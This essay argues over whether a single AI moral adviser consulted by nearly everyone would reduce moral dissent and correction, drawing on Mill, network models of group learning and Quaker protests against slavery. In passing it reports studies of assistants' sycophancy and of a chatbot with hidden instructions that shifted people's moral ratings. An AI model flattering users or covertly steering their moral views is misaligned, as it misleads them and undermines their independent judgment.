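# Moral dissenters, moral change, and the effect of one widely consulted AI judge

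## What moral dissent is, and the argument that one AI judge would suppress it

Moral dissent is disagreement with the accepted moral view of a practice. In 1688, a handful of Quakers in Pennsylvania declared slaveholding wrong, though the governments, courts and churches around them accepted it. Today no country's law recognises a right to own another person, and hardly anyone would defend such a right in public. Many moral views that people now take for granted began as dissent, and philosophers, historians and psychologists have studied how such views arise, spread or die out.

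More than a billion people use AI assistants, and some ask them moral questions. If nearly everyone took such questions to the same system, and its answers followed prevailing opinion, fewer people might come to disagree with that opinion, and fewer of those who did might trust their own judgment enough to say so.

### Dissenters, consensus and progress

A moral dissenter is someone whose moral judgment of a practice differs from the one that prevails among people with the power to change it. The definition specifies those people because a consensus always belongs to some group. The past acceptance of slavery, often attributed to "everyone", was the consensus of owners, legislators and voters. It left out the views of the enslaved, who far outnumbered the free on some Caribbean islands. An enslaved woman who thought her enslavement unjust was a moral dissenter even if most people she knew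 agreed with her. A person today who wants slavery back is also a moral dissenter. Dissenters may be right or wrong, and they may speak or stay silent.

Moral change is any lasting shift in accepted moral views, and moral progress is a shift for the better. Philosophers dispute how much to count as "better". Tiribelli (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, separates a broad sense of moral progress from a narrow one. In the broad sense, any morally desirable change counts, such as a fall in homicide, whatever caused it. In the narrow sense, which she takes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, a change counts only if it came from people using their moral capacities, such as reasoning about the rules they live by. The narrow sense covers abolishing slavery, ceasing to condemn sex outside marriage, and coining a concept such as sexual harassment, which lets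 people name a wrong they could not previously explain to others.

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, assume less about moral progress. Their "Minimal Principle" holds that progress has occurred if a change in values alters behaviour so that catastrophic, large-scale suffering becomes substantially less likely, without a matching rise in human rights violations. This is only a sufficient condition, and it does not specify a particular set of values. They kept it minimal deliberately, because if they could list the right values, engineers could simply program them.

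"Correction" is a stronger word than "change" because it implies an earlier mistake. A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can say that slavery was always wrong and that people discovered this. An anti-realist denies that there are such truths but can still say that defenders of slavery were mistaken, because they relied on falsehoods about the people they enslaved and imposed rules on them that they would have rejected for themselves. On this view, correction means bringing moral verdicts into line with the facts and with one's other commitments. For a proceduralist, whether a change is a correction depends on how it came about, for instance whether people answered objections and learned from experience.

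Realists and anti-realists could in principle do without dissenters if some other source of evidence or criticism served as well. This is harder for proceduralists, because if hearing objections is part of what makes a change a correction, a society without objectors cannot correct itself, however good its views are.

### Language models as judges

An AI judge is an AI system that people ask for moral verdicts or advice. It needs no official standing. A chatbot becomes an AI judge when somebody asks it, for example, whether to report a friend's tax fraud. Current assistants run on language models, programs that developers train to continue text. The model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next.

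Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability it assigns to the fragment that actually comes next. The resulting "base model" has no settled verdict of its own, and can continue an abolitionist pamphlet or a planter's defence of slavery, depending on which it receives. The later stage, preference training, gives the model something closer to a settled verdict. Raters, who may be people or other AI systems following written instructions, compare possible answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer.

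*Justice After Identity* (2026), an article on language models and justice, points out that the choice of training texts shapes the base model before preference training begins. The base model is therefore not a neutral record of human morality. Developers can add neglected moral traditions to the training text or recruit more varied raters, but they must then decide how much weight each voice gets, and whether a hateful position should get any. So at both stages, someone at the company decides, knowingly or not, whose consensus counts.

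One attraction of a machine judge is consistency. People expect a judge to give two defendants the same sentence for the same act in the same circumstances. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would have this virtue. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes the advisor as disinterested and free of emotion, giving the same advice whenever the circumstances and the moral criteria are the same. Users would supply most of those criteria, within limits set by moral experts. Liu and colleagues doubt that this suits human beings, because people weigh their values differently in different contexts, and this flexibility helps them respond to new situations. Values can also shift quickly, as they did for many who watched the video of George Floyd's murder, and an advisor using criteria set before the shift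 would miss it.

Consistency is different from uniformity, because an advisor that works from each user's own principles can be consistent and still tell two neighbours opposite things. "Uniformly consulted" means that nearly everyone asks the same judge, and the worry about dissent arises when that judge also applies one set of values to everyone. A thousand human judges make many different errors, and anyone who compares their rulings can see the disagreement. When a single consistent judge is wrong about a kind of case, it is wrong about every case of that kind, and there are no rival rulings to reveal the error.

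### Earlier statements of the worry

Kenward, a psychologist, and Sinclair, a philosopher, made the central argument before chatbots were widely used, with self-driving cars and sentencing software in mind. They argued that engineers who build a machine to make or advise on moral decisions have to choose its values. Widely accepted principles, such as human rights, are too general to determine whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian. Engineers therefore use the values of the likely users, which is also good business because people trust systems whose judgments match their own. As a result, the machines reflect the moral status quo.

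People then come to rely on them, because handing over a decision saves effort and worry. It can also ease the conscience, because advice based on how people actually behave may excuse conduct that their professed values condemn. Kenward and Sinclair compare the likely outcome with "frozen accidents" in English employment law, where rules written for masters and servants continued to apply to employers and employees. In their account, progress has come from minorities who won over majorities by argument, example and sometimes self-sacrifice. When a person accepts the machine's verdict, these minorities cannot influence that decision.

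However, they set a low standard of proof, which is only to show that people will sometimes follow a machine when they might otherwise have followed a progressive human voice. Some of those people might have followed a demagogue instead, and they leave out the bad influence that the machine displaces.

Kenward and Sinclair also reject the obvious remedy of programming more progressive values, because engineers have no mandate to choose such values for everyone and people tend to resent anyone who seems to claim moral superiority. They expect people to resent machines in the same way, though they knew of no study that had tested this directly.

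Tiribelli has a similar fear about a different mechanism. Following Buchanan and Powell, she lists conditions that large-scale moral progress needs: technology for spreading ideas, free expression with dispersed control over communications, exposure to other societies' ways of living, and a habit of giving reasons instead of appealing to authority or tradition. She worries that algorithms sort people into like-minded groups, where they meet fewer unfamiliar views and gradually lose practice in moral reasoning. One AI judge for everybody would do nearly the opposite, since all groups would hear the same thing, but it would still tend to weaken dispersed control and the habit of giving reasons. It might also be harder on dissenters than the sorting Tiribelli describes, because a closed group can shelter an unpopular verdict until its members are ready to argue for it outside.

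Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, have also encountered this problem. Yang (2024), in *ProgressGym*, warns that existing alignment methods are susceptible to contemporary moral blind spots, and proposes algorithms that learn from nine centuries of text how moral views have changed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends building systems that adapt as moral views evolve. This is sensible, but it assumes that people's moral views will keep evolving while they take advice from those systems.

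Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, trace the problem to an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that under ideal conditions, rational agents who kept talking would come to agree on a single ethics. Someone who accepts the axiom can see a uniform judge as a faster way to reach an agreement that people would have reached anyway. Leibo and colleagues reject the axiom and argue that designers should manage lasting moral conflict instead of trying to remove it.

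*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) gives the most concrete recent version of this argument, comparing language models' advice with that of online communities. The models hedge most on abuse, threats to safety and controlling behaviour, the topics on which the communities most strongly favour leaving. On this account, the danger to moral diversity is the "cumulative displacement of situated judgment by averaged defaults", which can happen even if no single answer does harm.

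### The dampening argument

Put together and made explicit, the worry becomes the following argument, the dampening argument.

1. Past moral corrections began as deviant verdicts.
2. The corrections depended on people reaching those verdicts and voicing them.
3. A uniformly consulted AI judge gives everyone the same verdict on the same case.
4. That verdict leans towards majority opinion.
5. People move towards the verdict that they receive.
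6. The good dissent that a society loses in this way outweighs the bad dissent that it avoids.

Conclusion: a society with a uniformly consulted AI judge makes fewer moral corrections than it otherwise would.

Premises 3 to 5 imply only that there would be less dissent, good or bad. The argument also needs premise 6, because dissent includes calls for persecution as well as for abolition, and a society that heard less of both might have fewer new errors to correct.

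Whether premise 1 is true depends partly on history and partly on how progress is defined. In Tiribelli's narrow sense of progress, the premise is close to trivial, because any move away from a near-universal view has to start with somebody. In the broad sense, it probably has exceptions. Violence may fall because a country grows richer or its police improve, without anyone first holding an unusual opinion about violence. The useful historical evidence is about how much the deviant verdict contributed to a change.

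Evidence for premise 2 has to come from comparing verdicts that people published with verdicts they kept to themselves, or places where dissenters could organise with places where they could not. An AI judge could interfere with reaching a verdict or with voicing it. People who consult it before thinking the matter through may never arrive at the deviant view, and those who already hold that view may decide to say nothing when the judge gives a different verdict.

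To test premise 3, researchers can put the same case to a system in many wordings and on behalf of many different askers, and see whether the verdict stays the same. The premise also describes a situation that does not yet exist, in which nearly everyone asks one judge. Rocha (2026), in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said 1.2 billion people use the company's assistant ChatGPT every week, or about one person in seven. Google's Gemini passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*.

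The market is also divided. TechRadar's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) cites Sensor Tower, an analytics firm, which put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% in May 2026, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%, with users quite ready to switch. Usage appears more concentrated when measured by time spent. OpenAI said in an earlier announcement, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, that people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined, which would be four-fifths of the total. The three companies' assistants could also have the effect of a single judge if they gave the same moral verdicts.

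People can also use an assistant without consulting it on morals. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified conversations from about 639,000 users and found that people sought guidance on what to do in their own lives in roughly 6% of the conversations. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of those. Ethics was a separate category, smaller than any of these four. The smallest of the four had 11%, so explicitly ethical guidance accounted for less than one conversation in a hundred. The true share of moral advice is surely higher, because a question about whether to leave a husband or report a colleague would be classified under relationships or careers.

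The same data count against premise 3 in another way. Anthropic found sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. A judge that sides with whoever is asking gives two parties to a quarrel opposite verdicts. Anthropic then trained newer models to resist sycophancy, and the rate in relationship guidance fell by half from one model to the next. This is a clear gain in honesty, and it also brings the system closer to the judge that premise 3 describes.

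Testing premise 4 requires comparing a model's verdicts with the full range of human verdicts on the same cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) did this with real-life dilemmas and found that models agreed with people where people agreed with each other. Where people were divided, the models tended to approximate the majority and drew on a narrower range of values. Here too, it matters which majority is meant, because the people who wrote the training text, the raters and the world's population may have different ones.

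Some experiments have begun to test premise 5. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated an immoral event on a nine-point scale and then discussed it for a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to push ratings below the midpoint up and ratings above it down. The ratings moved, and the change lasted. This shows that a short conversation can shift moral judgment when it is designed to do so. It is weaker evidence about ordinary advice, which comes without a hidden instruction to persuade. Liu and colleagues note that users can also ignore an adviser or seek a second opinion. If Kenward and Sinclair are right about resentment, people may accept the machine's verdict when it matches common practice but resent it when it requires more of them. That would strengthen the dampening argument, since the judge would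 have more power to confirm the majority's views than to unsettle them.

Premise 6 is the hardest to test because it requires some estimate of how often dissenters turn out to be right, how much good the right ones do, and how much harm the wrong ones do when they prevail. Anyone who sorts today's dissent into good and bad must use today's moral standards, which a future correction would change. Past dissent is easier to sort, though historians know far more about the dissenters who won than about those nobody heard.

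## Mill's argument for hearing dissent, and models of how groups learn

A society can have good reason to listen to its dissenters even if most of them are mistaken. John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for this in *On Liberty* (1859). His second chapter gives four grounds for letting people voice an opinion that nearly everyone rejects: the opinion may be true, it may be partly true, people who never hear an accepted truth challenged come to hold it as a prejudice, and in time they forget what it meant. Mill was arguing against censors and hostile neighbours. An AI judge punishes nobody, so the only parts of his argument that apply to it are those about the loss of opposing opinions, whatever the cause.

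Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have also built mathematical models of how groups settle on an answer. These models formalize Mill's fear that a group may agree too soon and then stop looking.

### Mill's four grounds

Mill argues that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility, because they decide the question for others without letting them hear the other side. Feeling certain does not by itself involve that assumption. Mill's most telling example is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, whom he considered the gentlest and most enlightened ruler of his age. Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians because he sincerely believed that their religion would dissolve society. Anyone who wants to suppress an opinion because they trust their own judgment must suppose that their judgment is better than Marcus's.

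Mill raises an objection to his own argument. Governments collect taxes and fight wars on fallible judgment, and nobody thinks they should stop, so why may they not also ban an opinion they believe is harmful? He answers that people are entitled to rely on a belief only because it has survived open criticism. A government can therefore act on a belief while leaving its critics free, but if it bans the critics, it loses its grounds for confidence in the belief.

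This is a good answer to a censor who claims to be certain, but it works less well against one who reasons from probabilities. A censor who thinks an opinion has one chance in a thousand of being true, and would do great harm if it spread, can favour a ban without claiming to be infallible. Mill could correctly reply that this estimate is trustworthy only while people remain free to dispute it. But that shows only that the estimate will become unreliable after the ban, not that the ban was a mistake when the censor imposed it.

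Mill also denies that truth prevails on its own. He lists religious movements before Luther that the authorities crushed, including the Lollards and the Hussites. In his view, a true opinion has the advantage that people keep rediscovering it until one rediscovery comes at a time when it can survive. If so, anything that makes rediscovery less frequent does damage, even without persecution.

Mill thinks that dissent most often deserves a hearing because the accepted opinion and its rival each hold part of the truth. His example is Rousseau, who attacked eighteenth-century admiration for civilisation. Mill thinks the prevailing opinion was nearer the truth than Rousseau's, but that Rousseau supplied what it lacked, such as the value of a simple life. This argument fits disputes in which two real goods compete, such as order and reform, but it fits the dispute over slavery badly because it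 is hard to name any truth in the slaveholders' position.

Mill's argument also depends on his claim that very few people can weigh two opposed positions fairly, so the balance has to come from a struggle between committed opponents. If an AI judge could weigh them fairly, this part of his case would favour consulting it. Present language models do not obviously meet that condition, since *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that they draw on a narrower range of values than people do.

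The remaining two grounds apply even when the accepted opinion is the whole truth. Mill says that if nobody contests it, people hold it as a "dead dogma" because they cannot say why it is true, and they give it up at the first plausible objection. He makes an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. In morals, he thinks, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the case for its rivals.

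Mill therefore argues that people must know the rival case well. They must hear the objections "from persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost for them, not just from their own teachers, with the refutations attached. But if an important truth has no opponents left, he says, people must imagine some and give them the best arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent. So he prefers sincere dissent but accepts an imitation, and experiments can test whether the imitation works as well.

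Mill's evidence that doctrines lose their meaning comes from the Christians of his day, who professed to believe that the poor are blessed and that one should not judge others, but followed the customs of their class. He blames the absence of opponents. A simpler explanation is that these maxims are very hard to live by, and people would neglect them even if critics attacked them often. Fierce controversy can also empty a doctrine of meaning, as it does with party slogans. Mill partly admits this when he says that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, and that calmer bystanders are the ones who benefit.

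The claim about dead dogma has a similar weakness. Hardly anyone today could state the best case that educated people once made for slavery, but the conviction that slavery is wrong doesn't seem any weaker. Mill himself says that human well-being can almost be measured by the number of important truths that people no longer dispute. He regards the loss of live opposition as a real drawback of that agreement, though smaller than the benefit. By his reasoning, a society where everyone consulted the same AI judge, and the judge was always right, would suffer this loss but still gain overall.

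In his third chapter, Mill extends the argument from opinions to ways of life. He says people should be free to try "experiments of living", at their own risk, so that others can see how they turn out. This chapter is more relevant to AI advice than the one on censorship, because in it Mill criticizes custom, which influences people without force. He complains that his contemporaries asked what people of their station usually did, until it no longer occurred to them to want anything else. Someone who asks an AI what people generally think is right, and then does it, has much the same habit.

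Mill supports the chapter by comparing Europe with China. He thought Europe had improved because its peoples were so unlike one another, and that China had stood still for thousands of years because everyone followed the same maxims. This is a caricature, since Chinese moral thought changed a great deal in that time, for instance when Buddhism arrived and when later Confucians responded to it. The comparison therefore adds little to the case for experiments in living, which has to rest on Mill's reasoning.

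### Objections from Stephen and Marcuse

James Fitzjames Stephen, a barrister and journalist who later became a judge, attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993) explains that Stephen valued liberty only as a means to the well-being of society. He thought the worth of any liberty depends on its advantages and disadvantages in the circumstances, which no simple principle can settle in advance. Stephen also held that morality works largely through people's fear of one another's disapproval, which restrains them far more often than the criminal law does. On that view, a society cannot keep its moral rules if it removes all social pressure from the people who reject them.

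Reformers use disapproval too, which is a difficulty for Mill. An abolitionist who thought less of neighbours for owning slaves was applying the kind of pressure that Mill deplored. The best reply available to him is that people can condemn what others do and still give a fair hearing to what they say. He asks readers to judge an opponent's honesty and fairness, but never to infer bad character from the side the opponent takes. Few people manage this with an opinion they find monstrous.

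The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in his *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), was mostly unimpressed by Stephen's book but thought it contained the right arguments against Mill's *On Liberty*. Sidgwick objected that Mill, a utilitarian who judged rules by their consequences, had nevertheless tried to lay down absolute practical maxims. Anyone who agrees with Sidgwick has to ask how much good and harm each kind of dissent does, as premise 6 of the dampening argument also requires.

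The critical theorist Herbert Marcuse objected from the political left in *Repressive Tolerance* (1965). He argued that equal tolerance for all opinions favours those that already prevail, so real tolerance now requires intolerance towards prevailing opinions and more room for views that society suppresses. In a passage quoted in Economic Sociology's *Herbert Marcuse's resonant and insightful words* (2015), he said that when a few powerful owners control the media, people acquire a mentality in which right and wrong are "predefined" wherever the vital interests of society are at stake. His remedy, which he called "liberating tolerance", was to tolerate movements of the left and withdraw toleration from those of the right.

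Mill has a strong reply to Marcuse's remedy of tolerating only some movements. Somebody would have to decide for everyone else which movements deserve toleration, and that is the assumption of infallibility Mill attacks. It is harder to dismiss Marcuse's diagnosis that freedom to dissent is worth little to people whose sources of information have already settled what they find thinkable. Mill similarly complained that most people had their thinking done for them through newspapers. The diagnosis would fit a single AI judge better than the television and press of 1965, because the AI would answer each person's own question and people would have no other judge to compare it with, whereas readers could compare newspapers.

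If Stephen and Marcuse objected that much dissent is foolish or vicious, Mill would agree. He thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred were incapable of judging anything not self-evident, and that few people's experiments in living would improve on established practice if others copied them. His case is that people are fallible and cannot reliably pick out the few valuable dissenters in advance, so a society that wants them has to put up with the rest. John Morley's *On Compromise* (1874) defends the same attitude, arguing that a person can hold a conviction earnestly and still recognise that it may be wrong.

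But dissenters are fallible too, and fallibility alone does not determine how much bad dissent a society should accept to get the good dissent. The eugenicists of the early twentieth century were also a reforming minority, and they were wrong. If mistaken dissenters do enough damage when they win, a society that admits it is fallible could still do better with fewer dissenters of every kind.

### How a group can abandon the better option

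Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has shown how a group of sensible people who share all their evidence can settle permanently on the wrong answer. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) begins with four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that seems more promising, so only the two who put it above 0.5 try the new one.

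Both are unlucky, and each gets a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four researchers hear both results and revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The most hopeful researcher's estimate falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and the other three fall lower still. Nobody now has a reason to try the new treatment, and they learn nothing about it by using the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The probability of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If the hopeful researcher had known only about her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have tried again.

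The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process over many rounds. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) calls option A "All Right" and option B "Better".

1. Option A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B succeeds slightly more often, with a probability of 0.501, but people think that its probability could be either 0.501 or 0.499.
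2. Each person starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those above 0.5 use B and the rest use A.
3. In every round, each person uses the chosen option 1,000 times and counts the successes.
4. Each person sees their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and updates by Bayes' rule.
5. The process ends when everyone uses A, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that B is better.

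If everyone uses A, the group gets no further evidence about B and stays with A. Zollman compared three networks of up to about ten people, running the simulation 10,000 times for each. In the "cycle", people form a ring and see only the results of their two neighbours. The "wheel" is a cycle in which one member is linked to everyone. In the "complete" network, everyone sees everyone's results. The cycle found the better option most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster when it succeeded.

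The reason is the same as in the medical example. In a complete network, a run of unlucky results reaches everybody at once and can turn them all against B in the same round, even though B is the better choice. In a sparse network, those results reach fewer people, so a few others continue to use B and produce the evidence that eventually persuades the rest. Zollman found that when only one person in six still used B, that person was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round in the complete network as in the most reliable network.

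When Zollman examined every possible network of six people, density (the share of possible links that actually exist) predicted failure, but unequal connections did not. The complete network, which has no centre, did worse than the wheel, which has a well-connected member that Bala and Goyal called a "royal family". In this model, the trouble comes from many people reacting to the same evidence at the same time. A central source, such as the royal family or an AI judge, can cause that, but so can a crowd in which everybody talks to everybody.

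Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of values for how much better B was, how many trials people ran in each round, and how many people took part. The sparse network's advantage appeared only when learning was hard, that is, when there were few people, little data and two options of nearly equal quality. With ten people and 1,000 trials a round, the advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

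Larger groups also gained little from sparse connections. With 100 people and B at 0.501, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. A gain of less than one percentage point hardly justifies learning about a hundred times more slowly. In an earlier version of the article, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they say only that the findings should make people less confident that the effect is common in real communities.

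In every model that Rosenstock and colleagues examined, a group does better if its members hold different opinions for a while before they agree. Reducing communication is one way to achieve this, but it means members see less of the evidence. Everyone can still see all of it if the group instead includes some stubborn members, or some who keep exploring an option that looks worse. The finding therefore supports having dissenters more than it supports isolating members from each other.

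Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that diversity of this kind matters only for difficult problems. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions did better with limited information, because their members tried a wider variety of things. He describes exploration as a public good because the explorer bears the loss if a new option turns out worse, as it probably will, while the whole group benefits if it turns out better. People who consider only their own interests will therefore explore too little. The same is probably true of moral dissent, because dissenters can lose friends or a livelihood while any benefits go mostly to others.

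### Whether moral questions yield this kind of evidence

People in these models learn from results that they can count, and some moral disputes are partly about such results. For example, opponents of a reform often predict that it will cause disorder. When Sweden banned parents from hitting their children in 1979, other countries could see whether the predicted disorder followed. Experiments in living are supposed to work the same way, by letting people see how an unfamiliar practice turns out.

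In other disputes, people disagree about what counts as a good result, which never happens in Zollman's model. A planter who measured success by the sugar harvest could have observed any number of harvests without learning that slavery was wrong. He could see the suffering of the people he enslaved, but he gave it little or no weight. The people with the best evidence about slavery were also largely cut off from those who made the laws, so more communication between the two groups, rather than less, would have helped.

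The model also assumes that people have nothing left to learn about the familiar option. Moral practices fit the model only partly. People in a country without divorce learn little about what divorce would be like, but they can still learn a good deal about marriage without divorce if unhappy wives begin to speak about their marriages. A society can discover how bad an accepted practice is before anyone has tried the alternative, so its mistakes need not be as permanent as those in the model.

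Most importantly, moral dissenters usually offer arguments. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) grants that the evidence in models of this type provides "at least a very limited notion" of argument. But people have to add up many trial results, each one draw among thousands, whereas anybody can examine a moral argument once one person has thought of it. If people could easily recognise a good moral argument, dense communication would be ideal and a society would need only one person to speak up. The long delay between the first protests against slavery and its abolition suggests that recognition is often slow, perhaps because accepting the conclusion would mean giving something up or because it sounds absurd. In that case, somebody has to keep repeating the argument for years.

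Zollman's 2025 survey also covers a few models in which people exchange arguments. In one, by Borg and colleagues, whether communication helps a group depends partly on whether its members pass on arguments against their own position. That resembles Mill's demand that people hear the other side in its strongest form. We can't infer from the network models' percentages how often a real society will miss a moral truth. But the more general point that a group can lose a correct view by agreeing too early does seem to apply to moral questions, at least where good arguments are hard to recognise.

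### A hundred thousand attempts, or one

Mill wrote that liberty is the one unfailing source of improvement because it allows "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals". A simple calculation shows how much the number of centres can matter. Suppose that a society of 100,000 people accepts a practice that is wrong, and that each person, thinking independently, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of concluding that it is wrong. The probability that a given person fails is 0.9999, and the probability that all of them fail is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 100,000 times, which is about 0.00005. So the probability that at least one person succeeds is

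1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.99995.

On average, ten people will reach the correct verdict. A single judge with the same ability as an ordinary person has a 0.0001 probability of reaching it. The table shows how these figures change if people think in blocs whose members always reach the same verdict, or if the judge is better than an ordinary person.

| Who makes the attempt | Chance that someone reaches the correct verdict |
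|---|---|
| 100,000 independent people | 99.995% |
| 10,000 blocs of 10 people | 63% |
| 1,000 blocs of 100 people | 9.5% |
| 100 blocs of 1,000 people | 1% |
| One judge, no better than an ordinary person | 0.01% |
| One judge, 1,000 times as likely to succeed | 10% |
| One judge, 9,000 times as likely to succeed | 90% |

Real people are far from independent, because they read the same books and listen to one another. Zollman's survey describes how quickly this can reduce the number of separate attempts. In a standard example, people take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag, and each announces whether red or blue seems more common in the bag. If the first three people all say red, the fourth will sensibly say red too, even after drawing two blue marbles and one red. So will everyone who follows with a similar draw, and a long line of announcements may then contain little more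 information than the first one or two. In experiments, some people go by their own marbles, which helps those who come after them. Zollman (2010) adds that conformity makes groups more reliable in some conditions, and that even when it does harm, some ways of reducing it do not help.

A large population can also fail because its members share an error. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone believes a falsehood that makes the correct verdict unreachable, and that otherwise each person has a 2 in 10,000 chance of reaching it. The average chance per person is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that anyone succeeds is now only about one half, and adding more people would hardly raise it. A judge with access to other societies' records might avoid such an error if its makers had not trained it to agree with their own society.

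The table shows that a single judge has to be far better than an ordinary person to match a crowd of independent thinkers, but the comparison is unfair to the judge because it leaves out persuasion. Ten people who correctly see that a practice is wrong still have to persuade everyone else, whereas people already follow the judge in the dampening argument. If each correct dissenter has a 1 in 100 chance of winning over the society, the chance that the society corrects its error falls from 99.995% to about 9.5%, and a judge with a 10% chance of being right would do slightly better.

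The crowd regains the advantage over several generations. If each new generation makes its own independent attempts, with the same 9.5% chance of correction, the chance that the society has corrected the error passes 50% after seven generations and reaches 63% after ten. These figures illustrate Mill's point about rediscovery. A judge with a 50% chance of being right gets one attempt. If it fails, it gives every later generation the same wrong answer, unless its makers retrain it in a way that reopens the question.

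All of these comparisons assume that the judge replaces people's own thinking. If everyone thought a question through before asking, the judge would add one more attempt to the 100,000. The danger depends on how many people stop trying, which affects the chance that a correct dissenter wins over the society much more than the chance that one appears. If half the population accepted the judge's wrong verdict without reflection, the remaining 50,000 people would still have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct dissenter. But the average number of such dissenters would fall from ten to five, and the chance that one of them won over the society would fall from 9.5% to 4.9%.

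## Quakers against slavery, 1688 to 1776

For more than sixty years, Quakers in colonial Pennsylvania and New Jersey told their leaders that slavery was wrong, and the leaders did little about it. The Quakers, or Society of Friends, are a Christian group that formed in England around 1650. They kept careful minutes, so historians can follow the dispute from the first written protest in 1688 to 1776, when the leadership resolved to expel members who refused to free the people they owned. For much of that time, a small committee decided what members could publish, so the case is a useful example of one body vetting moral arguments for a whole community.

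Local Quaker congregations belonged to a monthly meeting, which admitted and disciplined members. Quarterly meetings ranked above the monthly meetings, and the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, which made the rules for the region, ranked above both. Instead of taking a vote, the clerk recorded the "sense of the meeting", a general agreement that Quakers took to reflect God's will, so a proposal could fail if enough people held out against it. Members who broke the rules could be disowned, or expelled. Disowned members could still come to worship, but they could no longer take part in the group's decisions.

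### The Germantown protest

Slavery took hold in the region almost at once. *John Woolman's Intersecting Testimonies against Enslavement, Colonialism and the Rum Trade* (Soderlund, 2023) describes a ship that brought 150 Africans to Philadelphia in 1684, where residents bought them within days. The next year William Penn, the colony's Quaker founder, told his steward to buy enslaved workers rather than indentured servants, because he could keep them for life. Some Quakers already had doubts. In 1671 George Fox, the movement's founder, had urged slaveholders in Barbados to free the people they held after a term of years, perhaps as many as thirty.

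In April 1688, four German Quakers at Germantown, near Philadelphia, went much further. Their two-page protest, reprinted in full in the National Park Service's *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688*, starts from the Golden Rule. They asked whether any reader would agree to be sold for life. Europeans at sea were terrified of capture by Turkish slavers, and the four men thought it worse for Christians to enslave people. They argued that black skin gave nobody more right to enslave a person than white skin did. Many of the Africans had been stolen, they wrote, so whoever bought them was no better than the thief. They also accused owners of causing adultery by separating married couples and giving the wives to other men.

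The four men made two further arguments aimed at Quakers in particular. They warned that people in Europe had heard how Quakers treated human beings like cattle, and that some no longer wanted to emigrate. They also argued that slaveholding conflicted with Quaker pacifism, asking whether masters would take up the sword against slaves who rebelled, and whether the slaves did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as the masters had to keep them enslaved.

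The four men ended their protest by asking that, if slaveholding was a good thing, somebody explain why Christians were free to practise it, which nobody had yet done. The replies, which *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery* prints below the text, contain no such explanation. The monthly meeting thought the matter too "weighty" to meddle with and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which in June called it "a thing of too great a weight for this meeting to determine" and sent it to the Yearly Meeting. In September the Yearly Meeting judged it not "proper" to decide, because the question concerned so many other places.

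Historians interpret that last reply slightly differently. In *Quakers and Slavery*, Soderlund (1985) takes it to mean that the local Quakers felt unable to forbid slave trading while Quakers elsewhere took part in it. In *Moral Commerce*, Holcomb (2016) says the leaders pointed to the number of Quakers who owned slaves. On either reading, the protest failed without anyone having to say its arguments were wrong.

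As far as Soderlund knows, the four men never raised the subject again. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *A Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony* (1843), the Quakers' own history of the affair, reports that its compilers had searched diligently for the paper and feared it no longer existed. The paper survived, and Haverford College now holds it. But most of the later dissenters had probably never read it, and they had to work out much the same arguments again. Mill thought true opinions depend on this kind of rediscovery.

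### Petitions through the proper channels

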